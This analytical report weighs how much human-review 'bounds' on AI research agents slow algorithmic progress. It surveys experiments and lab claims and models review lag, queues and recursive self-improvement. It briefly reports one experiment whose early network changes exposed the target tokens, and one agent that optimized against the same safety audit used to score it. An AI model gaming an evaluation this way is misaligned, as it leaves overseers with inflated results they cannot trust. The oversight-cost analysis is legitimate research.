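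The most awkward finding in neural architecture search is how well random search performs. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as a leading architecture-search method on two standard benchmarks. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020), compared eight methods on five datasets and found that many barely beat the average network drawn at random from the same space. The networks' overall layout, which humans had designed, and the training tricks mattered more than the parts the methods searched for.

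Random search did much worse in the autoresearch experiment, where it achieved about a quarter of TPE's gain. This is probably because human designers had filled the older search spaces with networks that work, while more than half of the random configurations in the autoresearch experiment ran out of memory. Li's data fit this explanation. Random picks from the configurations the agents had already chosen reached 0.988 within 50 runs, compared with 0.965 for random picks from the whole menu.

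Whoever writes a good menu of approved changes has therefore already done much of the research. This is encouraging for developers considering a menu if their approvers know the field well and keep the menu current. It also means that how much research speed is lost depends on the approvers' skill, which no experiment on agents can measure.

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues tried the opposite extreme, an evolutionary search that was given no layers or optimizer, only basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. The search started from empty programs, copied the better ones with random changes and discarded the oldest. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then several later refinements such as averaging a model's weights over the course of training. The search space contained major inventions, but working programs were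 so rare in it that the search needed a huge number of trials on tiny image-classification tasks, and most of what it found was already known.

Language-model agents can search a large space much more efficiently because they have read the literature and don't need to discover gradient descent by chance. But this knowledge may also keep them close to published methods.

### Newer models confined to the optimizer

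A later test supports that suspicion. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company Prime Intellect describes letting two agents work on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The goal was to train a model of 124 million parameters to a target loss in as few steps as possible. The model, the data and the architecture were fixed. The agents could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initialization and related settings, so these were module bounds around the optimizer.

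One agent ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7. Over two weeks they did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 processor-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, against 2,990 for the best human entry. Opus's 2 percent lead is modest, and fewer steps do not always mean less time, since a complicated optimizer can make each step slower. The agents also had help from Prime Intellect's staff, who intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

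The winning recipes combined published optimizer variants, many of which other contestants had posted during the same weeks. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

An agent that only combines public methods loses very little research speed when limited to a pre-approved list, provided that somebody adds those methods to the list quickly. A maintained list might even help, because neither agent reliably checked for new public submissions during a run. Opus found Contra-Muon, an important part of its record, only because staff had to restart it and it then reread the submissions.

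The agents may have had some ideas worth trying, even though their search for new ones failed. They often tested new optimizers without first retuning the learning rate, and Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped some promising directions too early. It describes its results as closer to a lower bound on what such agents can do. Better testing could turn some of those failures into gains, in which case restricting agents to a pre-approved list that excludes their own inventions would slow research more.

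### The comparisons still missing

Only settings-only bounds and module bounds have had anything like a direct comparison. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best searches under each were about equally good. Menu bounds have had no such test. Li's agents had a menu throughout and Prime Intellect's had an open optimizer throughout, so neither project compared tighter and looser bounds on the same task. None of these experiments let agents change the whole pipeline, including the corpus and reinforcement learning. Agents have taken on larger research projects with fewer limits, but those projects had no bounded group for comparison.

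A small version of the missing experiment would give one agent, with TPE available as a tool, the same task under settings-only, menu and module bounds and with an open pipeline. At Ferreira and colleagues' budget of three 24-hour runs per condition, the four conditions would need 288 processor-hours. That would cost under $1,000 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of running the language model. Repeating the experiment with 100 times the training compute would cost nearly $90,000, but only this larger version could show whether looser bounds let agents find gains that grow with scale.

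## What AI research agents contribute when their changes are not bounded

Bounds slow research only if agents would have found something useful outside them. Several projects have let agents propose almost any change, with little fixed except the evaluation. Their results fall into four kinds: tuning, which changes existing numbers and switches; engineering speed-ups, which make the same calculation run faster; recombinations, which join published methods or apply one in a new setting; and new methods, which have no close published precedent. Bounds that allow only settings changes would block both recombinations and new methods, while an up-to-date menu of approved changes would block mainly new methods.

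### Which generated ideas survive a test

Language models write research ideas that look convincing but often fail when tested. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that tests the ideas automatically. One model writes a batch of ideas in plain language, a coding model turns each idea into a change to baseline code, and a scheduler runs the changed code on GPUs. The first model then receives the scores and writes the next batch.

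The system worked on two tasks. In pretraining, it had to lower the loss that a 124-million-parameter model reaches in 25 minutes. In post-training, it had to improve GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Si and colleagues allowed any kind of idea but kept the evaluation fixed. They had to change how the final score was computed, because several early changes to the network had given the model access to the tokens it was supposed to predict.

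Three language models each ran ten rounds on both tasks and wrote about 3,900 ideas in total. A language model then sorted the ideas into those that only changed existing configuration and those that needed new code.

| Task and model | Ideas that needed new code | Best result from tuning | Best result from new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (baseline 3.255, lower is better) | | | |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
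| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 3.147 | 3.141 |
| Post-training accuracy (baseline 48.0%) | | | |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 50.4% | 61.6% |

Limiting agents to changing settings would have blocked most of these ideas but little of the improvement in pretraining. With Opus, the best tuning idea reduced loss about 95 percent as much as the best new-code idea. The new-code category also includes ideas that mix new code with tuning. Opus's winning recipe combined architecture changes with tuning and with averaging the model's weights over time, so part of its gain came from tuning.

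In post-training, tuning added about 2 points of accuracy with GPT-5 and Opus, while new code added 12 to 14. Tuning made up only about 25 of GPT-5's 500 ideas, though, and fewer than 20 of Opus's. Sonnet tried tuning about 200 times and got the best result of all.

Sonnet's result depended on discovering that the GRPO algorithm worked better on this task without two of its standard parts, which reweight and limit the updates when the model has changed since it generated its answers. The sorting counted this as tuning, presumably because the baseline code already had a switch for it. In a pipeline without that switch, bounds that allowed only changes to settings would have blocked the discovery.

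Most new code made results worse. In pretraining, ideas that needed new code averaged a loss of 3.42 to 3.89, depending on the model, well above the baseline. Tuning ideas averaged 3.25 to 3.33. A human reviewer who had to judge each out-of-bounds idea before anyone tested it would therefore spend most of the time on bad ones. Letting agents test such ideas on small models and send only the successes to review would take much less of the reviewer's time, but the safety team would have to allow the small tests.

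The agents' best pretraining recipe cut the time to a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Human contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had reached 2.1 minutes by December 2025. On a log scale, the agents' speedup was about a fifth of the humans', although the humans had worked for much longer and shared their results. In post-training, Sonnet scored 69.4 percent, slightly higher than the best entry from a Stanford graduate class, which scored 68.8 percent.

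Si and colleagues did not measure novelty, but they noticed that several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models had no tool to look up. One of these ideas was a layer that mixes the last few tokens into the current one before attention. This is decent evidence that models can reach current research ideas by themselves. It also suggests that a menu of approved changes that was updated from new papers would have admitted such ideas within months.

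They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to generate better ideas by rewarding it for good test results. This improved the average idea but not the best one. During training, two simple changes, swapping the normalization layer and averaging the weights, went from 51 of 128 pretraining ideas to 119 of 128. Training agents on their own success rate may therefore make them more conservative, at least with this method. None of the winning ideas was tested at a larger scale.

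### Whether a wide range of ideas helps

If agents do better when they try very different things, narrow bounds could hurt their results substantially even when no single blocked idea looks important. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), Audran-Reiss and colleagues at Meta found in 2025 that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench, a set of 75 data science competitions. In *FML-bench* (2025), Zou, Lam and colleagues studied eight small research problems, such as learning from few examples or resisting corrupted data, and reported that diversity was associated with better results on six of them.

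The same benchmark separates academic changes, such as a new loss function, from engineering changes, such as tuning or fixing infrastructure. The academic share ranged from 25 percent for Claude Code, a general coding agent, to 84 percent for AIDE, a research agent running on GPT-5. Despite its high academic share, AIDE failed to beat the baseline on two problems. On one of them, Claude Code tied for the best score, even though it usually stopped after a small fraction of its allotted steps. Zou and colleagues suspect that being able to edit only one file at a time, a restriction much like module bounds, hurt AIDE's performance.

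The link between diversity and the final score was no longer significant in a larger, better controlled test. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt *FML-bench* with 18 tasks and gave six agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so that only their search strategies differed. The simplest strategy, which keeps a change only if the score improves, nearly matched the most elaborate one.

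The agents that did well had moved further from the starting code, and in a more consistent direction. Tight bounds may therefore limit how well agents do, since changes to settings barely alter a program's structure. But the distance may instead be a result of doing well, because an agent that keeps each improvement accumulates changes as it succeeds. The 2026 version also leaves out the share of academic changes, so the two versions can't show whether newer agents make more of them.

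### Engineering without new results

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, can improve code that engineers have already worked on. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a problem statement and a simple starting program, and language models propose improved versions, which the system tests and develops further. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used to train its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

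This engineering speed-up was in production, so it is more convincing than a gain on a toy model, but it is small. Transformer developers gained 1.46× a year between 2017 and 2023, and at that rate a 1 percent saving equals about ten days of progress. Bounds that allow only settings changes would permit this speed-up if they also allowed rewrites that produce the same outputs.

AlphaEvolve can find new designs too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), it improved a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But the team had to run a small search, work out why the results were worse on new data, fix the setup and search again. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding the constraints that steered the system towards valid answers.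 In both cases, people had already decided which program to improve, so these searches resemble module bounds more than an open pipeline.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left that decision to the agents. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose results the agents could not look up, and asked for a paper on each that was good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper.

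The agents did all the engineering, including renting processors, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with problems such as a bug in the agent software. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

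Both graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents investigated them poorly. They tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ones within hours and settled for negative results. One agent planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, although both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that it spent its $3,000 in about two days.

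Two papers are a tiny sample, and neither question was about making training more efficient. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also say they don't know how much frontier development needs open-ended research of this kind, rather than improvements to a fixed score.

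An agent that drops its boldest ideas after weak tests loses little if it isn't allowed to pursue them. Its human colleagues might gain more from those ideas, since they could properly test the good ones from the agent's list of early hypotheses.

### Automated alignment researchers

The strongest evidence that agents can produce original methods comes from work on making models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score for the others to see.

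The agents could use almost any training method and data, but could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. They also had to preserve the general abilities of the model they were training. On all ten problems, the leading method outperformed the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven problems that the humans worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, which could try about 150 methods per problem and learn from each result, while the humans had one attempt. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them, which suggests that they were not short of ideas.

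Most of the agents' methods recombined existing ones. On sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, extending a published approach. On power-seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, usually with a well-known algorithm. A menu of a few published methods would have allowed the core of nearly all this work. Agents that searched more widely did neither better nor worse, which agrees with the later version of *FML-bench*.

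Chen and colleagues then ran two agents that could test a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human experts' ideas scored 36 and 41, about the same as the methods the agents found without the novelty requirement. Performance on the target tests stayed the same or improved. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

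This shows that agents, when asked, can produce more unusual methods that work. But the evidence comes from two runs, and a language model assigned the novelty score. A high score may also mean an unusual combination of known parts, so it does not establish that the agents invented anything comparable to a new architecture.

Chen and colleagues also bounded their agent, though for a practical reason, to keep trials cheap. They let Claude Sonnet 5 change only the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with only 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on an automated safety audit, against 72 percent for the released version. The agent had optimized for this same audit, which inflates the result. Still, on that measure, an agent confined to the data came surprisingly close to the work of a whole alignment team.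 In the small models, by contrast, restricting the training objective mattered more than restricting the data, so how much module bounds hinder research may depend a lot on which module the agent can change.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI report much larger contributions from agents inside their own companies. Anthropic says Claude sped up training code by about 52×. That figure measures how much faster a piece of code runs, which depends on how slow the code was at the start. It is not a compute-equivalent gain at the frontier, so it can't be compared directly with the 9.6× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to all changes after the transformer. AlphaEvolve's saving of 1 percent is a better guide to how much improvement remains in code that a company's engineers have already optimized.

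In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work. The figure comes from ratings made by Anthropic's own models, and the rise is remarkable if those ratings are even roughly right. The figure measures who directs the work, not how much the work improves the next model.

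In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. That figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed despite help. Kirgis and colleagues mention another OpenAI claim, that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. They note that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this claim.

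All these figures are self-reported, and none gives the agents' share of algorithmic progress. Their share of the work can be a very poor substitute. Suppose that agents lead 26 of 100 projects and each of those saves 0.2 percent of training compute, while one human-led project halves it and the rest save nothing. The agents then lead 26 percent of the projects but supply about 7 percent of the log gains. Their share of the gains could equally exceed their share of the work, if an agent finds the one big improvement. The companies could measure the agents' contribution by removing their changes from a finished training recipe and seeing how much efficiency is lost, as Gundlach and colleagues did for older components.

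### Whether the cost of bounds will grow

Sorting the main results by the tightest bounds that would have allowed them gives a rough picture of the cost today.

| Result | Kind of contribution | Tightest sufficient bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, best post-training recipe | Tuning, including one switch in the algorithm | Settings-only |
| Si and colleagues, best pretraining recipe | Recombination and tuning | Menu, if it lists the parts |
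| AlphaEvolve, faster Gemini training | Engineering speed-up | Settings-only, plus a rule for code with matching outputs |
| AlphaEvolve, better probes | New design for a small classifier | Module |
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary methods | Mostly recombination | Menu |
| Chen and colleagues, methods chosen for novelty | Unusual recombination or new method | Module |
| Kirgis and colleagues, two papers | Engineering, with no useful new method | None needed |

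One interpretation is that agents mostly refine and recombine existing ideas, so limiting them to a good menu of pre-approved changes would slow research only a little. The table largely supports this, as do the results from Karpathy's agent, which mostly did tuning, and Prime Intellect's agents, which made no progress when they had to be original. The table gives less support for limiting agents to changes in settings, since only two of the seven results would have been possible under that limit.

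Agents may instead be becoming more original, in which case limiting them to pre-approved changes will slow research more as they improve. Some evidence supports this too. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, an older research agent running on GPT-5.4 produced the least original ideas, but a new system that has the model rework a graph of concepts from earlier papers scored higher on novelty. When the ideas were carried out, the new system's also won more comparisons than those of other AI systems.

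However, these gains in originality came mostly from changing the system around the model or the goal it was given. None of these studies applies the same measure of novelty to several generations of models, so there is almost no data on how novelty changes from one generation to the next, which is the trend that matters most for the second reading. A developer might also suddenly lose much more research speed to its bounds without any new model, just because it starts asking its agents for unusual ideas.

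How much such ideas are worth probably depends on the field. Requiring novelty worked fairly well for Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained small models against behaviors that researchers have studied for only a few years. It failed in the NanoGPT speedrun, where many people had already competed for tiny improvements. If so, leaving post-training fairly open and restricting pretraining more tightly would lose less speed than limiting both equally. A safety team may want the opposite, though, if dangerous behavior tends to appear during reinforcement learning.

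A developer that tracks the average value of its agents' out-of-bounds ideas may get little warning before the bounds start to slow research more. The best pretraining recipe that Si and colleagues found was a 1.8× speed-up. About ten gains of that size, multiplied together, would equal the transformer's 352×, so missing a single discovery as large as the transformer could outweigh years in which the bounds slowed research very little.

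## Calculating the slowdown

If reviewers take three months to approve a large discovery, the developer loses three months of its benefit, but if they refuse it, the loss lasts as long as the refusal stands. The lag therefore depends on how many gains fall outside the bounds, how much the reviewers approve, and how long they take. The formula below is this report's own simple model, not a published result.

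| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *q* | Share of all progress that comes from agents |
| *s* | Share of the agents' log gains that lies inside the bounds |
| *a* | Share of the agents' other log gains that reviewers approve |
| *d* | Months between a proposal and its approval |
| *t* | Months since the bounds took effect |

Progress is easiest to count in months, where one month of progress is the log gain the developer would make in a month without bounds. Agents supply a fraction *q* of each month of progress, and a share 1 − *s* of their contribution lies outside the bounds. So a fraction *q*(1 − *s*) of each month of progress has to go through review.

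Reviewers refuse a share 1 − *a* of it, and this loss builds up. After *t* months it comes to *q*(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)*t*. The approved part arrives in the end, but *d* months late. At any moment the last *d* months of approvable proposals are still in review, and they hold *q*(1 − *s*)*a*·*d* months of progress. Adding the two losses gives

lag = *q*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *a*)*t* + *a*·*d*]

for any *t* greater than *d*. Before that, no proposal has come back from review, and the lag is just *q*(1 − *s*)*t*.

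The formula assumes that progress would be steady without the bounds and that *q*, *s*, *a* and *d* stay constant. It also assumes that agents keep working at full strength while their proposals wait, that they don't switch to other ideas after a refusal, and that human researchers don't pick up ideas the reviewers rejected. Each of these assumptions is wrong to some degree.

### Worked cases

| Case | *q* | *s* | *a* | *d* | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
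|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve everything | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 months | 2.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Reviewers refuse half | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 months | 5.3 months | 9.5 months |
| Reviewers refuse half, agents supply a quarter of progress | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 months | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |
| Slower reviewers refuse a tenth | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6 months | 4.6 months | 5.5 months |

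The value *s* = 0.3 is close to 28 percent, the share of log gains since 2012 that a generous menu without the transformer would have kept. Other bounds and starting dates give very different values.

When reviewers approve everything, 70 percent of progress arrives three months late, so research lags by 2.1 months (0.7 × 3). The lag grows for the first three months and then stays constant, because approved changes then leave review as fast as new ones enter.

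When reviewers refuse half, the lag after two years is 0.7 × (12 + 1.5), or about 9.5 months, and it grows by another 0.35 months every month. Because the developer now makes only 0.65 months of progress per month, it needs another 14.5 months to reach the point it would have reached by then without the bounds.

If agents produce only a quarter of progress, all these losses shrink to a quarter of their size. That may be closer to the present situation, although Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development refers to the share of work, not of progress. With the same bounds and reviewers, the losses would then grow fourfold once agents did all the research.

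Delay sets research back by a fixed amount of time, while refusal lowers the rate of progress. A safety team that could approve more changes with more time should therefore usually take it. In the last row, reviewers take six months instead of three but refuse only a tenth of the gains. This developer is worse off than the one with fast, strict reviewers for about the first ten months, and better off from then on.

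The approved share has to be measured in log gains, because a count of proposals can be very misleading. Suppose agents submit nine changes worth 1.1× each and one worth 10×. If the reviewers refuse only the 10× change, they approve 90 percent of the proposals but 27 percent of the log gains.

### From algorithmic lag to capability lag

A developer can make up for worse algorithms with more compute. If algorithms would have improved 3× a year, a lag of 2.1 months means the developer needs about 1.2 times as much compute for the same result, and a lag of 9.5 months means about 2.4 times as much. The same lags take more compute to offset if algorithms would have improved faster. At 10× a year, the factors are 1.5 and 6.1.

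The developer's models also lag by less than its algorithms do, because it keeps buying chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, then an algorithmic lag of 9.5 months leaves the developer's models a little under five months behind. This even split is approximate but fits the growth rates reasonably well. With compute growing 5× a year, algorithms supply about 41 percent of the combined log gain if they improve 3× a year, and about 59 percent if they improve 10×.

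### The review queue

The model treats the review delay as a fixed number, but it depends on how many proposals the reviewers receive. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest case, in which proposals arrive at random, a single team handles them one at a time, and the time each review takes varies randomly around an average:

mean time in review = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are per week, and the result, in weeks, includes the review itself. For a team that can complete 10 reviews a week on average, the formula gives:

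| Proposals per week | Mean time from submission to decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

The team needs spare capacity because proposals arrive unevenly. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save those idle hours for the next busy week. The closer the team is to full use, the longer each backlog takes to clear, so a small increase in capacity can save a lot of time. At 9.5 proposals a week, raising capacity from 10 to 11 reviews a week cuts the mean time from two weeks to less than five days.

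More productive agents can overload a review team that used to keep up easily. A team that can review 10 proposals a week and receives 2.4 decides each one in about a day. If the agents become four times as productive, the same team takes about two and a half weeks to decide each proposal. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also lists human review among the bottlenecks that can tighten as the volume of AI research rises.

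When proposals arrive faster than reviewers can decide on them, the excess is in effect refused. If 12 proposals arrive each week and the team decides 10, the backlog grows by two a week and passes 100 within a year. Even if the reviewers never formally refuse anything, a sixth of the proposals never get a decision, so the lag grows as it would if the reviewers had refused a sixth of the gains.

An agent on five-minute runs makes about 2,000 trials a week, so this team could review fewer than 1 in 200 of them. Most of the load has to be filtered out before it reaches the reviewers. For example, agents could submit only the out-of-bounds ideas that have already worked on small models. Halving the load from 9.5 proposals a week to 4.75 cuts the mean time from two weeks to about a day and a half. Reviewing the most promising proposals first would also help, because the undecided sixth would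 then contain much less than a sixth of the gains.

Hiring more reviewers may slow the share of progress that comes from humans, because someone who can judge whether a new optimizer undermines a safety case could probably also be doing research. The formula does not include this effect.

### Review while experiments wait for compute

Some of the review time may not slow research, because many proposals have to wait for computing power anyway. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, examines whether important improvements show up in small experiments. The team tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. The team estimated from the literature that improvements that depend on large amounts of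 compute give gains of 10× to 50× or more.

Multi-query attention, which saves memory, illustrates the problem. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew.

Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This conclusion rests partly on judgement, since the team ran its tests at only one size. He also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced processors, enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale.

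If a promising method must wait for hundreds of processors, reviewers can assess it in the meantime, so review adds delay only if it takes longer than the wait for compute. If the wait for compute is two months and the review takes three, review adds only one month, and the lag in the first worked case falls from 2.1 months to 0.7.

This works only if the reviewers can decide before the large experiment. A safety team may reasonably want to see how a new architecture behaves at scale before approving its use. The team would then have to do two reviews, one for the experiment and one for using the method, and could start the second only after the results were in.

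Refusals also slow research less when compute is scarce, because the processors a refused method would have used can run the next experiment in line. The developer loses only the difference in value between the two, which is small if there are many good ideas and large if the refused one was exceptional.

Experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. But heavy use doesn't prove that compute limits progress more than ideas do. An earlier attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

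### When barred agents turn to tuning

Agents barred from pursuing new methods will presumably spend the time on changes that the bounds allow. This would recover some of the loss, though probably less and less as the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly takes the low-hanging fruit, and further searching then brings in very little.

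METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 trying to improve on a highly optimized record from March 2026. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent of speedup, and spent most of their time on ideas that failed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labor fell much more slowly.

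The speedrun is a hard test because the agents started from its 78th record, after people had already made dozens of improvements to the code. In a less carefully tuned pipeline, agents might keep finding useful settings for much longer. But if the bounds lasted for years, the agents would eventually have few useful settings left to find there too.

If reviewers refuse half of the gains, the refusals lose 4.2 months of progress a year. If extra tuning made up half of that loss in the first year and none in the second, the lag after two years would be about 7.4 months instead of 9.5. A developer that judged its bounds by the first year would then underestimate the loss in the second.

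Module bounds can limit the gain from even excellent agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. The total compute is the sum of what the two parts use. If each part uses half of the compute and agents make one part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, a gain of about 1.8×. Even if the agents cut that part's compute to zero, the gain would not exceed 2×. To go further, researchers would have to improve the other part themselves, or the developer would have to let the agents change it.

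### Refusals that don't last

The formula treats every refusal as permanent, but reviewers can change their minds when the evidence improves. Forethought expects this to happen with gains that grow with scale, since a method that barely beats a well-tuned baseline today may beat it by a wide margin with more compute.

A refusal that reviewers later reverse has the same effect as a long delay. If they refuse half of the gains at first but approve each refused change a year after its submission, the lag levels off at 0.7 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 3), or about 5.3 months. If the refusals were permanent, the lag would pass that level after one year and keep growing. A rule that requires refused proposals to be reviewed again every year could therefore save a lot of time, if the review team has the capacity.

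Waiting does cause a larger loss when a gain grows with scale, but the increase may be modest. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 77× at 2017 compute levels to 352× at 2023 levels, roughly 29 percent a year. A developer without the transformer would have been behind by a factor of 77 at the start of a one-year wait and by a factor of 99 at the end. That is an increase of only 6 percent on a log scale, so nearly all of the loss comes from lacking the method, not from the growth of its advantage during the wait.

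Forethought uses the same reasoning to criticise AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. In the scenario, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithms advance more slowly than before. Forethought doubts that this combination would work. The same effect could lower *s* for a single developer with bounds as its training runs grow.

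### Growing research budgets

Growth in research spending can also keep the lag from rising in a straight line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research effort at the leading companies grows about threefold a year, based on data on staff and chips. If progress depends only on a developer's total effort so far, and refusals waste 35 percent of that effort, as in the second worked case, the developer is 4.7 months behind where it would otherwise be, since 3^(−4.7/12) is 0.65. The lag doesn't keep growing because effort triples every year, so most of the total is always recent.

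In this version, the lag from refusals grows toward a limit of 4.7 months. After two years it is 4.1 months, compared with 8.4 months in the original formula. However, this version assumes that researchers can make up for any refused idea by working harder on another. That is fairly realistic for small refinements to a transformer, but extra work on activation functions could not have made up for refusing the transformer itself.

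### Feedback from AI to research

The remaining complication is that better AI speeds up AI research, so a developer that falls behind this year may also have weaker agents next year. How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) asks when it would be strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in people or chips, and multiplies three quantities:

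1. The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence for this.
3. The number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). This is about 6.5.

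Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. This requires the second quantity to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

For the present value, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was little clear evidence of any benefit. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. The paper considers the survey figure very likely too high, but even that figure gives a result well below 15 percent.

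That average may still understate the effect of the newest models, because the benefit per point seems to be rising. According to the paper, the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, called its calibration "very loose" in a July research note for METR (2026) and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

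Feedback doesn't necessarily increase the lag in months. Suppose reviewers refuse 35 percent of all gains however good the agents are, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. The bounded developer goes through the same stages as it would have without bounds, but at 65 percent of the speed. After two years it is 8.4 months behind, whether the feedback is weak or strong.

But each month of lag sets a developer back further if algorithmic progress is speeding up. At a steady 3× a year, making up for an 8.4-month delay would take 2.2 times as much compute. If feedback raised the rate from 3× in the first year to 9× in the second, the same delay in the second year would take 4.7 times as much.

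Bounds might also prevent the acceleration itself. Burtsev describes the feedback with a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

*R* = *χG*/*σ*

Here *G* is the increase in research productivity that a more capable AI could bring, *χ* is the share of that increase that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and *σ* measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If refusals cut *χ* by 35 percent, an *R* of 1.4 would fall to 0.91, and the acceleration would not start.

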